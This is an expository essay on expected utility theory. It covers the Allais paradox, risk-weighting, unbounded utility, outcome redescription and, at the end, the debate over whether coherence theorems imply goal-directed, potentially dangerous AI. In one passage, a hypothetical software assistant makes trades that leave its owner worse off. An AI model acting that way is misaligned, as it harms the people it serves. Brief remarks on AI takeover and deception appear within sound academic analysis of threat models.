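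Let *x* be the utility of $500 million, *y* the utility of $100 million and *z* the utility of nothing. If you prefer A to B,

y > 0.10x + 0.01z + 0.89y, so 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z.

If you prefer D to C,

0.10x + 0.90z > 0.11y + 0.89z, so 0.10x + 0.01z > 0.11y.

No values of *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy both conditions, so diminishing returns to money can't explain the two choices.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who choose A and D. On her view, rational agents can differ in how much they care about what is likely to happen in the worse cases, as well as in how much they value each outcome. Her theory therefore adds a *risk function*, r, which changes how much weight a probability gets. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give the formula in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, it amounts to

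u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose r squares each probability, and that nothing has a utility of 0, $100 million has 1 and $500 million has 2. The four lotteries are then worth

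- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

so this agent chooses A and D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B over A, since B would be worth 1.09. With the squared weights, going from a 100 per cent chance of a prize to a 99 per cent chance costs more than nine times as much as going from 11 per cent to 10 per cent, although each change is one percentage point.

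Buchak's theory shows that people who choose A and D can be following an orderly rule. It doesn't show that the rule is rational, and agents who follow it can still be exploited by the money pump for independence unless they can stick to a plan.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described people who prefer bets with known odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on drawing red than on drawing white, but would rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. If they maximise expected utility, they must assign white a probability below 1/3 to make the first choice and above 1/3 to make the second. An agent that avoids unknown odds for its own sake therefore has no single set of probabilities with which to calculate expected utility, although avoiding them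 seems a sensible precaution, especially if someone else filled the urn.

### The parent's coin

The parent who would rather toss a coin for the old car than hand it to either child violates independence in a more basic way, by preferring a gamble to both of its possible results. Buchak's rule can't explain this preference. If the car is worth 1 to the parent whichever child gets it, neither result is better than the other, so the toss is also worth 1, whatever risk function the parent has.

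Parents who defend the toss as fair because it gives each child an equal chance presumably value something about how the decision is made, rather than the equal probabilities in themselves. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide which of them had behaved better. If the parent thinks the teacher equally likely to name either child, this also gives each child a probability of one half, but most parents would presumably still prefer the coin.

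A commenter on Fallenstein's post compares the parent with somebody collecting shells on a beach, who has room for one more and likes two equally. Unlike the collector, the parent has a reason to toss a coin, because the children will see that there are no favourites. This explains the preference well, but only by counting the toss as part of the outcome. If the only outcomes are the original two, the parent's preference is still inconsistent.

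Some moral views conflict with the theory in a similar way. If a driver recklessly endangers a pedestrian but luckily misses, many people think the driver has wronged the pedestrian. In expected utility theory, the value of the outcome "nobody gets hurt" can't depend on how likely an injury was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers such as Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum doubt that any version of expected utility theory can accommodate their moral views.

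### Can the value of lives rise without limit?

Wanting to save as many lives as possible, with each life counting equally, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Savage's theory also covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, and there the same goal leads to a contradiction. The contradiction comes from his last axiom, which implies that if one act is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act itself.

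A St. Petersburg game played for lives shows why. It saves 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average number saved is infinite, so the game is better than saving any particular number of people for certain.

A second game that saves one more person than the first, however the coin lands, must be better. But each of its possible outcomes saves a finite number of lives, and the first game is better than saving any finite number for certain. By Savage's last axiom, the first game is therefore at least as good as the second, which is a contradiction.

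Giving each extra life a little less value solves the problem only if utility has an upper limit. Otherwise, larger prizes bring it back, as they do with Bernoulli's logarithm. Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded, though Savage didn't notice this when he wrote them. Peter Fishburn proved it later.

Someone who finds the goal more plausible than the axioms can change the axioms. The post *Utility need not be bounded* describes a revised set that permits everything Savage's axioms permit and also allows utility to rise without limit, by giving games like St. Petersburg a secondary status and leaving out wilder ones. One commenter replied that people who give such offers even a little credence have preferences about them, so leaving them out makes the problem easier by ignoring part of it. The author answered that those preferences can't satisfy Savage's axioms either.

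A version of the problem also arises without infinite games. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that on your deathbed you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting any extra years is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

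If you prefer the first ticket to the last, either you would refuse one of the swaps or your preferences violate transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it sometimes refuses a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes, and *reckless* if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to a guaranteed prize. Expected utility maximisation is timid if utility is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded. Buchak's rule doesn't avoid this choice. If r squares probabilities, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still makes up for it.

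Suppose an agent with bounded utility values saving *n* people at n / (n + 1,000), which approaches 1 as *n* grows but never reaches it. Saving a million people for certain is worth about 0.999001, while a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 0.999. The agent would therefore choose to save a million people for certain over a 99.9 per cent chance of saving billions.

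An agent with a limit on its utility may also need to know about distant places and times. Saving a thousand people is worth 0.5 on this scale if nobody has been saved anywhere else, but only about 0.000001 if a million people have already been saved. The doctor with square-root utility had a milder form of this problem. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping people in extreme poverty would hardly matter just because many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

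Even with a limit, an agent can favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are genuine, the world is already close to the limit, and further benefits add almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer an action that helps only a few people, and only if the records are fake, to one that helps everybody if they are genuine.

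Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the good in individual lives, bounded theories sometimes recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Similarly, the doctor with square-root utility lowers every patient's chance of survival to be sure of saving somebody.

An agent could instead keep the value of lives unlimited and ignore very small probabilities, but this violates independence. The agent may prefer saving a billion people to saving nobody, yet be indifferent when the chance of saving them is small enough to ignore. Which outcomes the agent ignores also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each of which might be improbable enough to ignore.

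The choice between a limit and recklessness remains open. Wilkinson (2020) defends recklessness in *In defence of fanaticism*, while Barrett (2024) argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that common sense requires a more moderate view. Tarsney (2026) examines the arguments for both in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. The case for recklessness relies heavily on the idea that a person's life matters just as much no matter how many others are saved. The case against it is partly that the results are hard to believe, and partly that reckless agents violate principles, such as Savage's last axiom, that seem as secure as independence.

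Reckless agents may also violate continuity. Suppose the life-saver thinks there is some chance, however small, of saving infinitely many people. It already prefers that chance of saving a large enough finite number to saving a thousand for certain. Saving infinitely many would be better still, so it must also prefer the same chance of doing that. This holds for any chance above zero and any finite number of lives. An agent that started out counting every life equally would then let any finite number of people die for the slightest chance of saving infinitely many, which is an absolute priority like the minister's.

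## Can consistency be emptied by redescribing outcomes?

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume wrote that a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched isn't going against reason. He thought reason can correct a false belief behind a desire but can't criticise the desire itself. Someone with this preference could satisfy all four axioms. Their utility function would simply give the scratch a lower utility than the end of the world.

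John Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). An extreme Humean accepts any preferences. A moderate Humean accepts any single preference but thinks some preferences can't rationally be held together. If all you want from a train is to arrive early, for example, it is irrational to prefer the slower one. Circular preferences are irrational too. Someone who says the expected utility rule requires only consistency is a moderate Humean, and Broome argues that this position collapses. His argument depends on how we describe outcomes.

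### Splitting an outcome in two

Broome's main example is Maurice, who has cyclic preferences. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. He prefers the mountains to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

Maurice has reasons for these preferences, and it is hard to call him irrational. We can defend him by saying that "staying at home" is two outcomes. He has a pleasant week if he stays at home instead of visiting Rome, but he spends the week feeling like a coward if he stays at home instead of going to the mountains. His order of preference is then home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice. This order has no cycle, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit it. Philosophers call splitting an outcome this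 way *reindividuation*, because it changes which differences make two outcomes count as distinct.

Redescribing outcomes can make anyone's preferences transitive. The director of the drug company prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and has given no reason for it. We can still distinguish "X when the alternative is Y" from "X when the alternative is Z", and put the first at the top of the director's ranking and the second at the bottom. We can remove a cycle of any length in the same way. If we can always do this, transitivity rules out no preferences, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

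We can guarantee consistency by writing the whole menu into the description of each option. "An apple from a bowl with one apple" and "an apple from a bowl with two" then never appear on the same menu, so no choice from one bowl can conflict with a choice from the other. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that breaking the usual conditions of consistent choice then becomes "a logical impossibility".

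The independence axiom has the same problem. In Allais's example, people who choose a certain $100 million (A) over a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing (B), and then choose a 10 per cent chance of $500 million (D) over an 11 per cent chance of $100 million (C), break this axiom. But suppose they would feel terrible if they turned down a certain fortune and got nothing. "Nothing" is then a worse outcome in B than in C or D. Let $500 million be worth 2, $100 million 1, an ordinary nothing 0, and nothing with regret −10. B is worth

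0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99,

which is less than A's 1, while D is worth 0.2 and C only 0.11. These people now maximise expected utility. The parent who would rather toss a coin for the car can escape in the same way, by counting the toss as part of the outcome.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen thought that such cases reveal a mistake in the idea of consistency itself. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's behaviour isn't odd, but because adding an apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, it breaks one of the weakest conditions of consistent choice that economists use.

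*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (Sen 2012), defends the same view but accepts that there are practical reasons for using internal consistency conditions.

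A longer menu can also change what the chooser believes. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. The acquaintance then mentions that you could have cocaine instead, and you decide to stay at home. You change your mind because you have learned something about your host, even though you still have nothing against tea.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) try to reconcile Sen's examples with the standard theory. In the tea example, they distinguish the options on the menu from their possible outcomes. Tea in a house that you presume to be free of cocaine is a different outcome from tea in a house where people take it. In the apple example, they treat good manners as removing the last apple from the guest's options, and ask only whether the guest's choices among the permitted options fit a single ranking.

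Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that this gives manners too much weight. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, but leave the last pear. They propose treating the same item as a different option on different menus only when the menus differ in a feature the chooser cares about. Taking the last apple then differs from taking one of several, but taking one of two doesn't differ from taking one of three. A guest who took an apple from a bowl of two and refused one from a bowl of three would therefore still be inconsistent.

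This proposal keeps the condition from being empty, but we can apply it only if we already know which manners the guest cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think it confirms Sen's claim. When a person's choices look inconsistent, either the person is inconsistent or we have left out something they care about. An economist can never be sure which, because there is no limit to what a person might care about.

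How serious the emptiness problem is therefore depends on what preferences are. If they are just choices, we can't tell from them whether Maurice has one outcome called "home" or two, and any choices can be described in a way that makes them consistent. If preferences are judgements, Maurice is consistent only if cowardice really matters to him. Any set of choices could have come from a consistent person, but it doesn't follow that everybody who makes those choices is consistent, since someone like the director may choose in a circle without noticing.

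This helps a moderate Humean only a little. If the director sincerely says that X is a wonderful result when it beats Y and a terrible one when it beats Z, a Humean has no grounds for objecting. Consistency would still rule out some states of mind, but it would not rule out any pattern of choices.

### Which differences should count?

Several philosophers have looked for a rule that lets Maurice split his outcomes but stops people with weaker reasons from splitting theirs. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) tests their proposals on Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, but rather likes it when the alternative is Renault.

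Broome's own rule is that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a version that lets people list as many outcomes as they like but requires them to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Herb fails under either version because his Fiat shares are equally good whatever else he could have bought, so he can't rationally put them at both the top and the bottom of his ranking. Maurice passes if turning down the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes an outcome worse.

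No Humean can accept this rule, because under it some preferences are irrational on account of what they are about. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one, who accepts any choices as rational, or stop being a Humean.

The rule is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to see real ones. If feeling silly makes his week at home worse, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of his Fiat shares doesn't make them worse too. If feeling silly doesn't make the week worse, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. In her review of José Luis Bermúdez's book, Buchak reports his broader worry about using goodness in this way. A theory about which outcomes are better, rather than which ones people prefer, could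 be used to judge choices that nobody has faced before. But Bermúdez thinks it couldn't guide anyone, because people can't use the relation "better than" in their practical reasoning.

The documentary is a weaker objection than it looks, because feeling silly is unpleasant and so plausibly does make the week worse. The same is true of Herb if he would be miserable whenever he looked at his Fiat shares. Broome's rule would then excuse more people than Broome might have liked, but it would still not excuse the director who has no feelings about the matter and merely chooses in a circle.

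Dreier, in *Rational preference*, looks for a limit on redescribing outcomes that Humeans could accept. He asks people about choices that nobody could ever offer them. Maurice prefers staying home without cowardice to visiting Rome, and Rome to the mountains, so by transitivity he must prefer staying home without cowardice to going to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever the mountains are the alternative, but he can imagine it. If he would still rather go to the mountains when staying home carried no shame, cowardice doesn't explain his preferences and they are irrational.

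This lets transitivity rule out some combinations of preferences without dictating what Maurice cares about. It also fits the completeness axiom, which covers even pairs of outcomes that could never appear together.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that some reasonable people would fail Dreier's test. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves cities even more, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather be at home than in the mountains under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

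Dreier could reply that we have tested the wrong outcome. Mauricette's homesickness divides the outcome of going to Rome, not that of staying at home, so we should ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou anticipates a reply of this kind and objects that it asks too much of people, who would have to check every such comparison before they could call themselves rational. That objection is fair if the test is a method for making decisions, but it matters less if the test is only meant to define consistency.

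Herb is a harder case for Dreier's test, because he can pass it just by saying that he prefers Fiat shares offered beside Renault to Volkswagen shares. Filipović concludes that the test excludes nothing, since anyone with circular preferences could have imaginary preferences to match. Again, it matters whether they actually have them. Herb wants only a high return, and the other shares on offer don't affect what his Fiat shares will earn, so by his own standard he should be indifferent between Fiat beside Renault and Fiat beside Volkswagen. A Humean can therefore criticise him for choosing bad means to his end. If we drop the assumption that he cares only about returns, this criticism no longer applies, but he also begins to look more like Maurice.

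### Is it decision theory's problem?

Mamou thinks Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Textbook problems come with an unstated assumption that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If you bet on the colour of a ball, we assume that you care about the money and not about how pretty the ball is. The theory provides a test of whether your preferences are consistent given a complete description, but no way to tell whether the description is complete.

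Maurice can't claim that both descriptions of his holidays are complete. He is irrational if the three destinations cover everything he cares about, but not if cowardice also matters to him. Transitivity applies in both cases, and we need a separate theory of representation to determine which case is his.

In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most people preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. Psychologists usually treat these preferences as inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are inconsistent only if "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" are the same outcome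 for the people choosing.

Even in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, we have to decide which descriptions of the outcomes fit Maurice's situation. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a broadly described outcome is the average of the values of the more specific outcomes it covers, weighted by their probabilities. If Maurice thinks that staying at home is as likely to be cowardly as not, plain "home" is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, between Rome's 2 and the mountains' 1, and the ranking has no cycle. But when Maurice chooses, he knows what he is turning down, so he is never choosing plain "home".

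Filipović accepts that Mamou's assumption stops people from changing a description after the fact to excuse themselves, but he doubts that a theory of representation could settle which differences between outcomes count. If the theory relies on what people say matters to them, Herb will say that it matters a great deal whether Volkswagen shares are on offer. His interests then determine both how many outcomes he has and how he ranks them, so the two will seldom conflict. If the theory instead treats some differences as irrelevant even though he thinks they matter, it becomes another version of Broome's rule.

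There may also be no complete description for such a theory to use. A post about practical reasoning, *Rational Powers in Action II*, considers Mary, who prefers apples to pears. We could say she really prefers a fresh apple to a pear, but she might still choose a perfect pear over a dry, low-quality fresh apple. However much detail we add, somebody can think of one more that would reverse her preference.

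### Should consistency apply everywhere?

Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes according to the alternatives. An outcome, such as a week in Rome, would be something that people can choose and trade whatever else is available. We could still distinguish $100 that you stole from $100 that somebody gave you, since that difference doesn't depend on what else you could have had. But "home" would be a single outcome, and Maurice's preferences would be intransitive yet rational. Transitivity would be a norm for only some kinds of decision.

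Part of the case for this is that splitting Maurice's outcomes makes his preferences consistent without protecting him from a money pump. Suppose he has a ticket for the mountains. A dealer lets him swap it for Rome, then swap Rome for a week at home, charging a small fee each time. The dealer then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee and ends up with the ticket he started with and less money.

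Broome thinks this pump is unfair, and compares it to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the dealer hasn't tricked Maurice or used any knowledge that he lacks. Both are partly right. Maurice's first two purchases raise his utility from 1 to 2 to 3. The dealer's last offer then drops it to 0 before he responds, because it turns an innocent week at home into a cowardly one, and he pays a third fee only to get back to 1. So his loss comes from an unwelcome offer, not from conflicting preferences. If he knew the dealer's plan, he would stop at Rome, which is worth 2 to him whatever he turns down. Still, nobody can use money pumps to argue that Maurice's preferences among finely described outcomes ought to be transitive, because dealers trade only the holidays themselves, and an outcome such as a holiday without cowardice also depends on what he has turned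 down.

If transitivity doesn't apply to Maurice, he needs some other way to choose. He could take the first holiday he finds acceptable, which can't leave him switching endlessly between holidays. Filipović borrows this idea from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges decision rules by how accurate and efficient they are in a particular environment. On this view, we should ask whether such a rule works well for Maurice.

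Filipović presents this as only a sketch, and it leaves a large gap. To know where transitivity applies, we have to know when it is reasonable to let a rejected alternative affect our view of an outcome. It seems reasonable for Maurice and unreasonable for Herb. But Broome's rule was supposed to make that judgement, and the judgement is no easier when we are deciding where transitivity applies than when we are deciding how to describe outcomes. The proposal also breaks the link between being rational and having a utility function, since Maurice would be rational but have no utility function over his three holidays.

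### What else might reason demand?

If Broome is right, consistency is an empty requirement unless we say that some preferences are irrational because of their content. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that some are, using the example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains much as other people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will feel just as bad on a Tuesday, and when the day comes he minds it as much as anyone would.

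A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays can have preferences that satisfy all four axioms at any given time, if we give that pain a weight of zero. His preferences change when Tuesday arrives, so he might pay on Monday to move a painful operation to Tuesday and pay again on Tuesday morning to postpone it. He couldn't lose money this way if he could never rearrange his appointments, but most people would still think his attitude irrational.

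Under Broome's rule, he must be indifferent between agony on Tuesday and the same agony on Wednesday, because the day of the week doesn't make pain any better or worse. He prefers a slight pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. By transitivity, he must therefore prefer a slight pain on Wednesday to agony on Tuesday, but he doesn't. His preferences violate the axioms only once we add the claim that the day of the week doesn't matter.

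The added claim needs a defence, however. Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that a person's reasons depend on their own values, replied to Parfit in 2009 that we find the man irrational partly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. If we picture someone whose whole life fits this attitude, he may seem more alien than mistaken.

Robert Nozick proposed more modest additions in 1993. One is that people should prefer to have what they need to make any choices at all, such as being alive, unless they have a particular reason not to. This restricts what people may want, but it still allows someone to be willing to die for a cause. The profit seeker, the life-saver and the compromiser could all satisfy it, and none of them is indifferent to what happens on Tuesdays. Limits like these rule out some very strange goals without favouring either profit or saving lives.

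In the 1990s, the philosopher Jean Hampton argued that expected utility theory is not neutral about ends, because its axioms exclude some goals, including certain attitudes to risk. Its defenders often present it as a theory of means, which takes people's goals as given and covers only how to pursue them. In Allais's example, if outcomes are sums of money, the independence axiom rules out caring about having turned down a certain fortune, as people who choose A and D may do. If outcomes include regret, the axiom allows both that concern and their choices. A defender who wants the axiom to rule anything out therefore has to say which description is right, and so has to take a view about what is worth caring about.

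## Must a consistent agent steer the future?

An agent with consistent preferences might not try to bring anything about. The LessWrong commenter's claim covers people who both have consistent preferences and try as hard as possible to steer the future toward what they prefer. Some writers assume that any agent that satisfies the axioms must be steering toward something.

### A direction that doesn't depend on who is steering

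In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein presents the axioms as describing what it takes to steer the future in a consistent direction. Suppose you want to save as many lives as possible and have to pick a rescue plan at 12:01. Fallenstein doubts that the better plan could depend on whether you had a chance to decide at 11:59, because that doesn't change how many people each plan would save.

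Fallenstein then adds the condition that a direction for steering the world should depend only on features of the world, and not on which agent is "at the rudder". In the supporting example, Alice and Carol each have an AI with the same preferences and beliefs. Alice's AI controls the stock markets, and Carol's controls the world's nuclear weapons. Neither AI wants to blow up the Earth. But if each AI's preferences depend partly on whether it *could* blow up the Earth, the two have a conflict of interest despite being given the same preferences.

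This still allows people to care about who does what. You may object to an AI planning your whole life, but you have to want every AI to refrain, not just the one acting for you. In another of Fallenstein's examples, a manager could recommend an employee for a project he would love, but she keeps him on her own team and gives him a larger bonus to compensate. She needs to restate her reason for the bonus as a preference about the world, perhaps that he should get more if the company could have moved him and chose not to, and she may find that this isn't quite what she meant.

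The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require agents with similar preferences to agree, because it applies to one agent's preferences at a time. Suppose two fathers arrive at a burning school, and each cares only about whether his own child gets out. Each ranks gambles by his child's chance of survival, so both satisfy all four axioms. Both would describe their goal as "my child survives", but if the children are in different classrooms and the firefighters can search only one, the fathers will disagree about which one to search.

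For a single agent, the condition excludes very little. We can rewrite a father's goal "my child survives" as "Tom survives", which is a feature of the world. The difference in wording matters mainly when one agent hands its goal to another. An AI that copied the father's wish word for word would not look after Tom, because "my child" would then mean the AI's own child.

Fallenstein's condition also doesn't guarantee steering in the ordinary sense, because its outcomes can include anything the agent cares about in the past, present or future, such as "the robot twitched at noon".

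### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. The argument relies on the difference between a *state*, which is how the world is at one moment, and a *history*, which is the whole sequence of events and actions.

Many ordinary preferences are about histories. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. If we compare only where they started and ended, they have paid to go in a circle, like the professor with her contracts. But they wanted some time in Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

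Suppose a robot has three chances to twitch or keep still, and twitches every time. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. If we give the history with three twitches a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, the robot gets the highest possible utility by twitching every time.

We can do the same for any agent. Its *policy* is a list of what it would do after every possible sequence of events. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which all its actions follow the policy, and 0 to the rest. As long as the agent follows its policy, its expected utility is 1, however unpredictable its surroundings are, and no other policy can do better. We have seen that preferences based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, so there are always consistent preferences that fit the agent's behaviour, even if all it does is twitch forever.

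Shah's own version gave the agent a point for each step at which it followed its policy. Someone who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that this can fail if the agent may stop running. For example, if the robot's first twitch breaks it, it scores one point and then stops. If it kept still at the first step, it would lose that point but survive to twitch twice and score two. It would therefore maximise its points by departing from its policy. Scoring whole histories avoids the problem, because a single departure from the policy reduces the utility to 0.

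The robot isn't *trying* to twitch. If its goal were to twitch on as many days as possible, it would have reason to prevent its own breakdown. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each day, so that it lasts ten days on average, and could spend a day fetching spare parts that cut the risk to 1 per cent. It would then last a hundred days on average, so it should fetch the parts. But if we score whole histories by whether the robot follows its policy, fetching the parts would lower its utility from 1 to 0, because the policy doesn't include fetching them. And if the robot breaks down tomorrow, we can count the breakdown as part of a history with utility 1.

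Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this. Shah imagined an agent that can accurately predict the effects of anything it might do, but whose predictions don't affect what it does. Shah agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that doesn't follow from the axioms.

In a later comment, Shah gave another reason to doubt that we can infer much from the theorem about what an AI will do. Most of the axioms are about gambles. An agent that could predict everything with certainty would never face a gamble, so it would need little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes to satisfy the axioms. If advanced AI is dangerous, it would presumably be dangerous in a fully predictable world too, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make it dangerous.

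Shah's construction is an extreme case of redescribing outcomes. Maurice's defenders make his preferences consistent by adding one detail, cowardice, while the construction can include every detail of what the agent does.

### Does it matter what the agent really wants?

Grace replied in 2021 that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not only on its behaviour. Inventing preferences that would fit an agent's behaviour doesn't give the agent those preferences. In one of Grace's examples, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

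Grace also describes a software assistant that signs its owner up to a gym for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 more than at the start and can't go to the classes. We could suppose that the assistant simply likes agreeing to offers. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change how it weighs them, which would also change its behaviour.

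Shah asked what the axioms logically rule out, but Grace thinks we should ask what they make more or less likely. Suppose an agent is indifferent between buying a red ball and keeping its blue ones at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it is much more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less. An inconsistent agent is like two drivers who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats, so that they don't get as far in any direction as either would alone. Grace therefore expects agents to pursue their goals more effectively, on average, as they become more consistent.

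It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace's summary for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists several conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it worth attention, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The agent's makers might alter it instead, but they would probably try to match its preferences to their own, whether or not they cared about consistency. Grace notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply at all to something that has no preferences its choices could frustrate.

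Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the discussion of Grace's article that we don't know how to identify an agent's preferences except through its behaviour. He compared utility to health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But the concept wouldn't help a doctor trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points to understand what a healthy liver is like. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that good emergency medicine requires something like health points would still be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage" precisely.

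Ngo's objection makes it hard to apply Grace's argument to a particular machine, since we may not know which of its internal states are preferences. It doesn't rule out a difference between the two couples. We can ask the couples what they want, and may one day be able to learn something similar about a machine by examining its internal workings.

Grace and Shah disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah accepted that an agent that already cares a little about outcomes might come to pursue them more systematically. He used the twitching argument to dispute an earlier step, the inference from a system being intelligent to it caring about anything.

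### What an agent would do elsewhere

John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the theorem about the traveller and the three cities, thought it misleading to claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility. We often know what a system would do in many situations, not just what it did in one. If we also decide what counts as a resource or an outcome, we can use the theorems to learn something about the system. Wentworth's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in search of food and must use limited resources efficiently. If it swam toward sugar on the left of a dish but away from the same sugar on the right, we couldn't explain both movements by a utility function that depends only on sugar and rises with the amount it gets.

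A policy already covers what the agent would do in every situation, so knowing more about the agent's behaviour isn't enough by itself. We could still give a utility of 1 to histories in which the bacterium approaches sugar on the left and avoids it on the right. To exclude this, we must assume the bacterium cares about something like sugar, which can appear in more than one situation. Shah agreed that the theorems have content once we make such assumptions, and that the right assumptions for a particular system are often obvious. But the only assumption in the argument Shah was attacking was that an AI was intelligent.

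In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. You could in principle predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but you would usually do better to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win. For the twitching robot, a short program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough. A program that modelled the whole world and picked the action with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

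Some aimless behaviour is much harder to produce than twitching. An agent with an arbitrary response to every possible sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table with 2³⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The co-author who found the problem with Shah's scoring thought that such limits give us some reason to expect intelligent machines to have goals. These limits rule out most arbitrary policies but not simple ones, and as Shah replied, we could still build a robot that twitches at random.

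Shah objected to Fernandez's definition, arguing that many people can best predict their laptops by treating them as if they had goals, yet nobody needs to worry that a laptop will take over the world. Another participant answered that the definition should also cover a mouse, which has goals but isn't dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as our best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser.

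However, the definition has a practical drawback. To find out whether a proposed AI fits it, we might have to work out how the AI would behave and compare that with the behaviour of various utility maximisers. By then, we could probably say whether the AI would deceive us without first deciding whether it has goals.

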